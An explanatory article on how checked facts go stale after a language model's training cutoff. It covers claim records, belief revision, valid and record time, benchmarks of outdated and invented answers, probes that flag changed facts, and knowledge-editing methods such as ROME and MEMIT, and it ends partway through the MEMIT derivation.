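# Keeping verified facts valid as the world changes after a model's training cutoff

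## What does it mean for a checked fact to go out of date?

A checked fact is a statement that a person or program has compared with a source and found correct on a particular date. The statement "Adams is mayor" may pass a check in February and fail one in April, either because the city has a new mayor or because the newspaper that reported the election has withdrawn its story. This problem affects any store of facts, but it is especially acute for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they answer today's questions using text that people wrote months or years ago.

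### Where a language model's facts come from

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word a little more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If most of the text names the same person as prime minister, the model becomes more likely to give that name. In a later stage called post-training, developers use example instructions and human preferences to turn the text predictor into an assistant. The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. A model may also receive documents with a question, which is called retrieval, but without them it can draw only on its weights.

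The training cutoff is the latest date represented in a model's training data. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use it to define when a fact has changed since training. They treat a fact φ, such as who coaches a given football club, as a series of holders with start and end dates, and write a\*(φ, t) for the correct answer at time t. With τ as the model's training cutoff, the fact has "drifted" if

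a\*(φ, τ) ≠ a\*(φ, now).

A coach leaving after the cutoff and later returning does not count as drift, which is reasonable if the only question is who coaches the club today. The definition also assumes that the model holds every fact as it stood at τ. Real models fall short of this, as developers acknowledge in their documentation. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists each model's training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are July 2025 and February 2025 respectively. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives that model's cutoff as March 2026 but states that its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

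Old copies of web pages explain part of the gap. For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, and measured how well various open models predicted the text of each version. They call the best-predicted month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in their training data, yet they predicted the 2019 versions best. The researchers found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that training data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it had arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain plenty of old material, and deduplication software had missed copies with trivial differences. Models trained on the Pile, whose makers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia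 three times, were clearly best at predicting the March 2020 versions.

An early effective cutoff of this kind does not show that a model lacks all later information. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the Wikipedia method with a verb test, which gives models the words "In [year] there" and notes the year at which the most likely next verb switches from past tense to present or future. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, the Wikipedia method pointed to May 2019 and the verb test to 2022. Across 13 models, the Wikipedia estimates missed the training cutoff by 2.71 years on average and the verb test by 0.85. The two methods probably measure different things. Old wording can dominate the training text on a topic even when that text also includes later news, so an early effective cutoff indicates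 which version of a page carries most weight.

Asking about dated events gets closer to what a user cares about. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked many models 1,713 questions about news events and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, whose stated cutoff is January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Some of the drop from 1.25 to 0.93 reflects refusals, which rose from 29% to 47% of questions, so the model may have had more information than its answers showed.

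Stated dates can also be too early. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month, and looked for the month in which accuracy settled at a lower level. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy did not settle until June. For Claude Haiku 5.5, whose stated cutoff is June 2026, the month varied by subject. It was March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy, while accuracy on the prices of individual assets showed no detectable decline. These dates are approximate. When Li and colleagues redrew the sample of questions, Haiku's overall date mostly fell between March and July.

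### The claim record

A model's cutoff is therefore little help in judging whether a particular fact is still valid, because the weights don't store a source or a check date for any single fact. A claim record stores both, along with the claim itself, the person or program that checked it, and the verdict. The source field should identify a version as well as a title, since a web page can change while its address stays the same.

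Those fields are enough to repeat a check. Handling change also requires the period during which the claim is true, the period during which the system treated it as true, and a link to any newer record that replaces it. Marking an old record as replaced without deleting it is called supersession. A dependency record links a conclusion to the claims, sources or assumptions it rests on, so that people can find what else a change affects. Some records also have an expiry date, after which they must be checked again before anyone relies on them.

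Parts of this already exist in software that gives language models a long-term memory. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a commercial system whose entries have a start date, an end date and a pointer to their replacement. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores each memory with its text, time and source, and labels it "active", "needs verification", "historical only" or "superseded".

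### World change and loss of support

A claim that passed its check can fail later for two quite different reasons, and they call for different repairs.

A world change occurs when a claim that was true when someone checked it later stops being true. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The Sydney record should no longer shape restaurant recommendations, but it is still the right answer to the question of where the user used to live. The fix is to mark the record as true only until the date of the move. Only recommendations made after the move that treated Sydney as current need to be reviewed.

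Loss of support is a change in the source. Suppose a clinic's guideline cites a drug trial, and the journal retracts the trial because the investigators made up some of the data. The drug itself hasn't changed. The check was unsound from the beginning, though the checker had no way of knowing, so reviewers have to re-examine every use of the claim since it entered the guideline. Treating the claim as valid until the retraction date, as one would after a change in the world, would wrongly certify the earlier uses.

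Journals issue several kinds of notice about published work, and each bears on a claim record differently:

- A correction repairs part of a publication whose main findings still stand. Someone has to compare the claim with the corrected passage, and often it survives.
- An expression of concern warns readers of a possible serious problem while an investigation is open or after one has ended without a clear result. The support is in doubt, and it makes sense to suspend the claim for important uses.
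- A retraction withdraws the publication as something to rely on.

A retraction removes a paper's support for a claim but does not prove the claim false. Journals retract papers for plagiarism, missing ethical approval and duplicate publication, as well as for error and fraud. If the fault was duplicate publication, the surviving copy may support the claim just as well. Even a fraudulent paper can report something that honest studies later confirm. The right verdict after a retraction is usually "unverified" until another source supports the claim. Web pages are harder to manage because a publisher can rewrite or delete one without announcing it.

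A change in the world is easier to test in software than an error in the original fact, and at least one recent benchmark has focused on it. Wang and colleagues' program has separate states for memories that new evidence contradicts and for memories derived from bad ones, but none of the 100 cases in their benchmark uses either state.

### Revision and update

Logicians had worked out much of this distinction before language models existed. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the standard theory, known by their initials as AGM, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, two of the three had earlier studied changes in legal codes. The same problem arises in a legal code as in a body of beliefs, since removing one provision may mean also removing others that implied it.

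AGM separates giving up a statement (contraction) from accepting a new one while keeping the whole set consistent (revision). Neither has a unique outcome. For example, someone who accepts p, q, and "if p and q then r" and then learns that r is false must drop at least one of the three, and logic alone does not settle which. AGM gives conditions that any reasonable choice should meet, based on the idea of changing as little as possible. Contraction is a good model of retraction because a person can stop accepting p without accepting its opposite. The fit is imperfect, though, because contraction removes p outright, whereas a claim with a second, independent source should survive the loss of the first.

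AGM revision suits new information about a world that has not changed. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that learning of a change in the world needs a different operation, which they called update. To see why, suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of two pumps, A and B, is running.

Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of two pumps, A or B, is running. A gauge then shows that A is running. Neither pump has been switched in the meantime, so the engineer concludes that B is off. This is called revision. Suppose instead that a colleague goes to the pump room and makes sure that A is on. If A was already running, nothing has changed, but if B was running, both pumps are running now. The engineer now knows that A is on but not whether B is. This is called update, which changes each possible state of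 the world separately, just enough to make the new statement true, and then combines the results.

In both cases the engineer learns that pump A is on, but the correct conclusion about pump B differs, so the sentence alone does not settle which operation to use. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) objected that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. New information also seldom shows whether the world changed or an old record was wrong. In Yadav's system, if a new entry gives a different value for the same subject and relation, the system records that the old entry has stopped being true. This works well when a company moves a service from port 8000 to port 8080. But if someone had mistyped the port in the first place, the same rule would record that the wrong number was once right.

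### Valid time and record time

Databases deal with this by recording two time periods for each claim. Valid time is when the claim is true in the world. Record time, which database specialists usually call transaction time, is when the system held the claim as true. Yadav traces the distinction to a 1985 taxonomy by Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn, and it became part of SQL, the standard database language, in the 2011 edition.

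In this example, Adams becomes mayor on 1 January 2024. Baker replaces her on 1 March 2026, and the system receives this information on 10 April. Each period below includes its start date but not its end date.

| Mayor | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | from 1 January 2024, no end known | 5 January 2024 to 10 April 2026 |
| Adams | 1 January 2024 to 1 March 2026 | from 10 April 2026 |
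| Baker | from 1 March 2026, no end known | from 10 April 2026 |

To find who held office on 15 March, we look among the rows the system holds today for the one whose valid time covers that date, and it names Baker. To find who the system listed as the office holder on 15 March, we look for a row whose record time covers that date. The top row is the only one, and it names Adams. Both answers are correct, and an investigator may need both, for instance to establish whether someone who sent a letter to Adams on 15 March was careless or followed the best record available. A system that stored only one kind of time, and ended Adams's term on the day the news arrived, would keep her in office 40 days too long.

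Loss of support looks different in such a table. Suppose that on 20 May the city withdraws the notice behind the April entries and does not say who is mayor. Baker's row loses its support, and so does the end date of Adams's term. The system should close the record time of both rows on 20 May, keep Adams as mayor up to 1 March based on her original source, and mark the office as unverified from then on. It should not restore Adams for March and April, because the withdrawal of a notice about Baker doesn't show that Adams stayed. Letters sent to Baker between 10 April and 20 May need review.

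### How different facts change

Some facts never change, such as the number of protons in a carbon atom or the date of a past election. But a historian may still find that the document behind a date was forged, so even records of these facts need a source.

Some facts change on a schedule. A tax rate may run for one fiscal year, and a central bank announces its interest rate on known days. Although the new value is uncertain, a record can list the known date as its expiry date from the start. Resignations, deaths and company sales have no such scheduled date. Elbadry and colleagues built their test set of 1,342 facts around heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies because these change often and have start and end dates precise to the day. Many such posts combine the two patterns, since an election date sets the latest day a term can end but a scandal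 can end it sooner.

Populations, prices and ages change continuously. A claim like "The city has 412,000 inhabitants" therefore becomes inaccurate gradually, and someone has to decide how large an error matters. Storing a different fact sometimes avoids this problem, such as a birth date instead of an age.

Changes of definition are the easiest to miss. The solar system went from nine planets to eight in 2006 because astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet", and a town that absorbs its suburbs can gain thousands of residents without anyone moving. Pęzik and colleagues mention European workplace rules of February 2024 that set a biological limit of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The verdict on a worker's blood test can change even if the result stays the same, so a record of the verdict should name the standard the checker applied.

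Revisions to statistics are corrections, though they look like changes in the world. An office may publish an unemployment figure for March in April and revise it in June. Both figures have a valid time of March and differ only in record time. Li and colleagues allowed for this in their questions on US indicators by using historical editions of the Federal Reserve's database, limited to the figures available by the end of the month they were testing.

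## How do language models answer questions about facts that have changed?

Suppose Baker has replaced Adams as mayor, and someone asks a language model who the mayor is without giving it any documents. If the model answers "Adams", its training data may contain nothing about Baker, or it may contain both names and the model still defaults to the older one. The model may also answer "Carter", who has never been mayor.

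Each failure needs a different repair. If the model lacks a fact, it must get it from further training or a document. If it defaults to the older answer, it may only need a more precise question. If it invents an answer that matches no past or present record, it would usually do better to say that it doesn't know. Marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't show which of these failures occurred.

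### From dated questions to outdated answers

Researchers began to build tests for this problem around 2021. SituatedQA (2021) collected questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. TempLAMA (2022) turned facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, into fill-in-the-blank sentences with a year attached. StreamingQA (2022) drew dated questions from 14 years of news to track a model's performance as new articles arrived, and RealTime QA (2023) published new questions every week. FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues introduced in *FreshLLMs* (2024), has 600 questions about facts that never change, change slowly or change fast, including some that rest on a false premise. Models without web search did poorly on the fast-changing ones. These tests mainly measured whether an answer was right for its date. Many later tests also include unchanged facts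 for comparison and store the previously correct answer, so that researchers can count outdated answers separately from other errors. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict recent events, which keeps the answers out of the training data. They also found that performance declined over time.

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao et al., 2025) tested 15 models on facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations, treating the end of 2024 as the present. GPT-4o did best, answering correctly 72% of the time when the question named a single date and 76% when it named the whole period, such as a chief executive's full term. Scores varied more by subject than by wording, averaging 80% across models for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for organisations, probably because much less dated text exists about club transfers and committee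 chairs than about presidents. The models are now about two years old or more, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but a newer model may well have the same weakness wherever dated text is scarce.

*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes evolveQA, a set of 922 questions about less famous subjects, drawn from dated updates by the World Health Organization and by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Models were 6 to 31% less accurate on facts that had changed than on stable ones. They often picked the current answer from a list of options but gave an outdated one when they had to answer in their own words. A list makes the task easier because a model can eliminate the other options, but the gap still suggests that some of these models had learned the current answer and did not produce it unaided.

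WikiRecentChanges (Wallat et al., 2026) covers more recent changes, pairing about 2,400 Wikidata facts that changed in 2025 with 2,381 that did not. Phan and Nguyen (2026) report in *ViAdminShift* that starting the prompt with a line giving the date and the model's cutoff brought mostly small gains on that test.

In law, an old answer stays correct for the period it covers. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tests models on 3,050 questions built from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents, in which a later order may replace an earlier duty rate from a stated day. Some questions give a date and ask for the rate in force. Others ask for the rate "three years later", so the model has to work out the date before choosing the version. Where the correct answer has one date, a response with the wrong date scores zero, even if its content is otherwise right. The best of nine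 recent models averaged 68.5% across all tasks. On questions that left the date implicit, the top score was 59.7%, even though all nine models used step-by-step reasoning.

### When a model has learned both answers

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases in which a model has learned the new fact and still prefers the old one. They took 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and no post-training. For each handover, they compared the probabilities of the old and new holders' names after a plain question q, and again after a question that included a date d from the new holder's term. They counted a handover as a conflict if

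P(old | q) > P(new | q) and P(new | q, d) > P(old | q, d).

The analysis excluded handovers for which the new name was very improbable even with the date, meaning an average log-probability below −3, or roughly a 5% chance for each word fragment of the name.

The models preferred the old name in 53 to 54% of all handovers. This is barely above chance, which suggests that they had learned little about either name for many obscure posts. Conflicts made up 4.1% of the handovers that passed the filter for the smallest model and 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had 596 conflicts, compared with roughly 4,700 handovers in which it preferred the old name. In these small models, then, new facts were far more often missing or weakly learned than overridden by an older answer.

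Starting the question with a date restored the newer name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. This rate is partly due to the definition of a conflict, which only included cases where another dated question had already favoured the newer name. A comparison with an undated instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact is more informative. That instruction restored the newer name in only 15 to 42% of the same cases, so a specific date evidently has an effect beyond that of asking for current information.

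Hossain and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the preference arises. They copied the model's internal state at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one, and at the best layer this switched the answer in 72 to 85% of cases. But the best layers were near the end of the network, where the internal state already contains much of the answer the model is about to give. A second experiment avoids this problem by calculating the average change that a date makes to the internal state and adding it to undated questions. This switched 29 to 62% of answers, compared with 18 to 31% for a random change of the same size. The difference was large for the two Qwen models but only 5 to 7 percentage points for Mistral and Llama, so the evidence for a specific "newer answer" direction is much stronger for the Qwen models.

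Models may give older answers because more text contains them. A coach who left in 2020 after six years has had far more coverage than a successor with six months in the job, and Cheng and colleagues showed that training data also includes many old copies of web pages. Results from Elbadry and colleagues fit this explanation. In their tests of six small models, 850 answers named a past holder of a post that had changed hands since training. In 454 of these, more than half, the person had already left before the model's training cutoff. Neither study measured how often each name appeared in training, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

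### Vietnam's 2025 reform

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from ViAdminShift, a dataset of 7,995 questions in Vietnamese that Phan and Nguyen released in November 2026. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 communes, townships and urban wards with 3,321 new ones. The date of the change is exact, the right answers can be checked against official tables, and some places did not change. A typical question gives an old address in Bình Dương province and asks which province the place is in. The right answer is now Ho Chi Minh City, and the dataset stores Bình Dương as the outdated answer.

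Questions about individual wards (the paper's term for all the smallest units) fall into four groups, according to whether the province merged with another and whether the ward itself changed. Ngọc Long, for example, kept its name while its province, Hà Giang, became part of Tuyên Quang. This 2×2 design is meant to separate outdated answers from ignorance of Vietnamese geography, since a model that knows the pre-reform geography well should still do well where nothing changed.

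Seven small models that did not know about the reform answered 73 to 91% of questions correctly where neither the ward nor the province had changed. Where both had changed, they answered 0 to 1% correctly and gave the pre-reform answer 88 to 95% of the time. Phan and Nguyen point out that this comparison is weaker than it looks, because questions about unchanged places already contain the right name and a model can do well by repeating it. The fully unchanged group also covers only 43 wards.

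A separate experiment tested whether models that have information about the reform use it in their answers. The researchers asked 67 models short questions, each in three versions. One had no date, one began "as of" followed by a month after the reform, and one began "after the 2025 reorganisation". They counted a model as having the information if, when the question mentioned the reform, it gave the new province for at least half of a set of wards. The old province of each of these wards had been merged into one with a different name. Twenty models met this threshold. Only one of them, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, was among the 26 that the researchers ran themselves rather than through a provider.

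When the question had no date, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of these wards. The other six ranged from 24% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna to 55% for Muse-Glimmer, whose prompt template automatically supplies today's date. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 52% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 51%. When only the "as of" date was added to the question, six of the 20 models gave the new province every time. Undated questions alone would therefore have suggested that most of these models didn't know about the reform, although they could describe it correctly when the question included a date.

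Some models score higher if any mention of the new province counts as correct, not just answers that give it alone. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its undated answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually by giving the old province and then adding that it had since merged. Outside the Claude family, almost no answers named both provinces, and most errors gave only the old name.

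Someone who asks about a ward in a district that no longer exists may well want the old province, in which case a model that gives it is not wrong. To test whether this ambiguity explained the old answers, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names, without a district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85 to 93% of answers, so the old districts in the earlier questions seem to have led these two models to give the old province. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 still gave the old province for 82% and 49%, respectively, of the names that had also existed before the reform, so they favour the older answer even when the question doesn't mention an old district.

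Hints in the question can also help models answer correctly without knowing about the change. MiniMax-M3 did not pass the test for knowing the reform, yet its score rose from 0 to 43% when the question mentioned the reorganisation, presumably because it guessed a plausible neighbour for the merger. When the question gave only a date, the three models that guessed in this way scored between 1 and 8%, which makes the date the fairer test. However, the date also led two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to place wards in a neighbouring province when their province had not changed, and their accuracy on those wards fell by around 20 points.

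All this evidence concerns one reform in one country, and most of it comes from single runs. When the researchers repeated some tests, overall rates changed by up to 10 points, and adding a generic system prompt changed some individual results by up to 45 points. The gap between undated and dated questions is larger than that for most of the 20 models, but smaller differences between models could easily be noise.

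### Where to put the date

Operators often put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, and some providers insert it without telling anyone. Putting the date there is a weak way to get current answers. Phan and Nguyen compared placements of the date after seeing their main results, so the comparison is exploratory, but the effects are large. With reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of wards. Opening the question with "as of" and the same date reduced that share in all eight models that took the full set of tests. The share fell by 74 percentage points for GPT-6 and by 8 for Tencent's HY4, a drop small enough to be chance.

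These prompts differ in both wording and position, so the researchers tried the other combinations. Position matters even when the wording stays the same, since moving the sentence "today is [date]" from the system prompt into the question helped six of the eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Putting "as of [date]" in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse.

The likely explanation is that a date in the question specifies the period the answer should cover, while a date in the system prompt only describes the present. To use the current date when answering "Which province is this ward in?", the model has to recognize that the province may have changed and then choose the one that is correct today. Otherwise, it can still give the most familiar answer even with the right date available.

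An experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used system prompts to set the current year to each of 351 values. When asked for the year, models gave the one in the prompt in 94.6% of tests, but the year implied by their choice of verb tense changed to match in only 1.7%. They also found that the two behaviors come from different stages of training. Models learn the link between years and tenses from ordinary text, and learn to state the current year reliably during post-training. Verb tense is very different from knowledge of provinces, but the result shows that a model can repeat a date correctly while other parts of its output still follow the training data.

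Letting models look up the date doesn't reliably prevent outdated answers either. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns today's date, without telling them to use it. Five never used it. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time it did. When the researchers put the tool's result in the conversation themselves, or mentioned the date in an earlier message, 69 to 99% of answers still named only the old province.

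Some of these results change when a model reasons, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it a chance to connect the date with the question. With reasoning and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Claude Haiku 5.5 improved from 20% to 94% on dated questions. Results varied much more when the date was in the system prompt. GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province for 70 to 78% of wards, while Fable 5.1 put the new one first 90% of the time.

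When no date was given anywhere, reasoning did not remove the preference for the old map. Sonnet 5.5 fell from 51% to 9%, largely because it now often named both provinces, with the old one first. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a date already in the question, but it is less reliable at getting the model to consider that the answer depends on the date.

An address service or similar tool should therefore include the date in its question. A wrong date also does harm, because most models answer for the date given. When the question said "as of January 2025", which was before the reform, nine of 11 models correctly gave the old province in 88 to 100% of answers. The other two, GPT-6-Luna and HY4, often gave post-reform names.

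### Invented answers

When small language models get a changed fact wrong, answers that were never true are often more common than outdated ones. Elbadry and colleagues tested models with between 2 and 9 billion weights, comparing each answer with the full list of people or companies that had held a position. For positions that had changed hands since training, 52 to 86% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, matched no past or present holder. Larger models may invent answers less often.

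Zhu and colleagues tested the same tendency in EvolveBench with questions that nobody can answer, such as who will be president of the United States on a day in 2050. GPT-4o correctly replied "Unknown" 99% of the time, while Llama 3 8B did so only 2% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 98% of the unanswerable questions, although it recalled only 33% of the real facts when given a single date. Whether a model admits ignorance probably depends more on its post-training than on how much it knows.

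Partial knowledge of a change can also lead a model to invent changes that never happened. In ViAdminShift, DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer gave the right new province for 68 to 84% of wards but the right new ward name for at most 4%. When asked which ward now covers a place that the reform had left unchanged, Muse-Glimmer named a different ward 80% of the time. It had learned that nearly everything changed and applied this to places where nothing had. A test that covers only changed facts would miss this error.

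### Can a model signal that its answer is stale?

Users could check only the doubtful answers if the model flagged them, but its confidence is an unreliable guide because outdated answers are often confident. Elbadry and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when one next word is much more probable than the others and high when the probability is spread over many. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for answers naming someone who had left the position before the cutoff, and 2.93 for invented answers, but the ranges overlapped heavily. A filter that flagged the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of those naming long-departed holders, and 31% of them were more confident than the typical correct answer.

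The researchers then looked for a signal inside the network. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers in a model's internal state h as it begins its answer and combines them into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are values learned from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The label was whether the correct answer had changed since the model's cutoff. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.95 on facts they had not seen in training. Methods based on confidence, or on internal signs of truth and uncertainty, averaged 0.49 to 0.57. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models encode whether a stored fact has changed since training, separately from whether their answer is correct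 or uncertain.

A probe cannot literally detect that a fact changed after the training cutoff. If a football club sacked its coach a year after the cutoff, the model's fixed weights contain no record of the sacking for a probe to read. The probe must be using something else that correlates with change.

One candidate is expected turnover. If holders of a post leave at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance that the post has changed hands t years after the cutoff is

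P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt).

If coaches leave at a rate of 0.5 a year and company owners change at a rate of 0.05, the chance of a change within one year of the cutoff is 39% for a coach and 5% for an owner. Within three years, it is 78% for a coach and 14% for an owner. A probe that picked up only the type of post and the year in the question could therefore rank many facts correctly without any information about the particular club or company.

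Elbadry and colleagues knew that the year could mislead them. Only questions about years after the cutoff can involve a changed fact, so in their first version a probe could succeed by checking whether the year was a late one. They therefore limited the test to years after the cutoff, and the average AUROC fell by 0.07. This removes the crudest shortcut but not the subtler one, because a question about 2026 is still more likely to involve a change than a question about 2024. The results by model fit this concern:

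| Model | Training cutoff | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.83 |

The probes did best on the models with the earliest cutoffs. The test covers the most years for these models, so the year in the question is most informative for them. The samples of changed facts were smaller for the newer models, which may also explain part of the pattern.

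The researchers' main evidence against such shortcuts comes from asking two models the same questions about posts whose holder had changed between the models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8% of comparisons. Since the wording was identical, they argue, the difference must come from what each model knows.

But the two probes were trained on different labels. A post that changed hands in early 2023 was labeled as changed for Llama 2 and unchanged for Mistral, because the models have different cutoffs. Probes that had learned only to recognize dates later than September 2022 and September 2023, respectively, would disagree in the same direction. Mistral's training data may also have included the new holder, giving it knowledge that Llama 2 lacked, but this test can't separate the two explanations.

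Two tests could show whether the probe measures only expected turnover. The first would compare it with a formula that uses only the year, the type of post and how long the holder had served at the cutoff, which Elbadry and colleagues did not do. If the formula also reached 0.9, the probe would add little. The second would ask about the same year for posts of the same type whose holders had served for similar lengths of time. A probe that measures only expected turnover should have trouble separating the posts that changed hands from those that did not.

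Hossain and colleagues' results support the sceptical reading. They trained a probe to recognise questions on which a model had learned the newer answer but preferred the older one. Their undated questions gave the probe no year to use, and the labels depended on each model's behaviour instead of a fixed cutoff. On subjects the probe had not seen, its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and for the smallest model it did no better than guessing. This does not refute the earlier result, because they tested different models and were trying to detect something different. It shows that cases in which a model could in principle correct itself are hard to detect from its internal state.

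Even if the signal reflects only how often a type of fact is expected to change, it could be useful. It would mark a football coach's name as more likely to be outdated than a company's owner, and a system could look up the riskier answers first. The signal seems to have little effect on the models' own answers. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a closely related direction from Llama 2's internal state, none of 300 answers changed, and in Mistral and Llama 3.1 fewer than 10% did. The study leaves open whether any of this holds for frontier models, which are far larger.

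A model could also estimate how old its knowledge is by comparing today's date with its training cutoff, but models are often wrong about the cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked models for their cutoffs, Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, although Anthropic gives August 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered April 2024 instead of January 2025. Guessing too early is the safer error, since the model would warn unnecessarily about facts it has up to date.

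A model that has learned about a change can mention it in its answer. Fable 5.1, for example, gave the old province and added that it had merged. That may be the most helpful answer for a person, since it covers both readings of the question, but software can misread it. Opus 5.5, with reasoning on and today's date in the system prompt, named both provinces and put the old one first in 96% of its answers, so a program that kept only the first name would have stored the outdated province almost every time.

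## Can new facts be written into a trained model, and do they stay there?

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's answer about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. Someone supplies a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "the city", "has as mayor" and "Baker". A program adjusts a small part of the network, or adds a small module to it, until the model answers "Baker". Researchers usually report three scores. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer, generalisation measures whether it still does when they reword the question, and specificity measures whether its answers about other subjects stay the same.

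### A layer as a store of keys and values

The most studied methods locate the part of the network that recalls a fact, then edit that part. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing a feed-forward network, which is essentially two grids of weights (matrices) with a simple function between them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and three co-authors looked for the layers that matter most for recall. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its representation of the subject, which usually spoiled the answer. Then they restored the original internal states one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, restoring states in the middle layers, at the last word fragment of the subject's name, did much to bring back the right answer. The feed-forward networks contributed far more to this effect than the other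 components did.

The researchers therefore treated the second matrix of such a network, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that reaches W when the model reads the subject's name. The value v = Wk is the list of numbers that comes out, and later layers use it to produce the answer. Their editing method, ROME, has three steps:

1. Compute k for the subject, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name, so that the edit does not depend on the preceding words.
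2. Search for a new value v\* that makes the model produce the new object. The weights do not change at this stage.
3. Change W so that k returns v\*:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the added term is a column times a row, called a rank-one matrix. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. When GPT-2 XL was edited one fact at a time, the new object became more probable than the old one in 100% of direct questions and 96% of reworded ones. Specificity fell only from 78% to 75%.

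### How one edit disturbs another

A small example shows why long sequences of edits are harder. Suppose C is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and k has length 1. The update then simplifies to W′ = W + ekᵀ, where e = v\* − Wk is the change the edit needs to make. For the key k₂ of another subject, the output becomes

W′k₂ = Wk₂ + e(k·k₂).

The dot product k·k₂ measures the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If it is 0.6, the second subject receives 60% of a change e meant only for the first. Another edit could repair the second fact by adding −0.6e for k₂, but the same overlap would also move the first fact by −0.36e, leaving 64% of the original edit.

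Small overlaps add up over many edits. If 100 edits each have an overlap of 0.1 with an unrelated key, and all need changes of the same size, that key's output moves by about one full edit when the changes point in random directions and by ten full edits when they all point the same way.

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, reduced this problem by solving for many edits together. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the desired values in V₁. It then finds the change Δ that gives the smallest total squared error on old and new facts:

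Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

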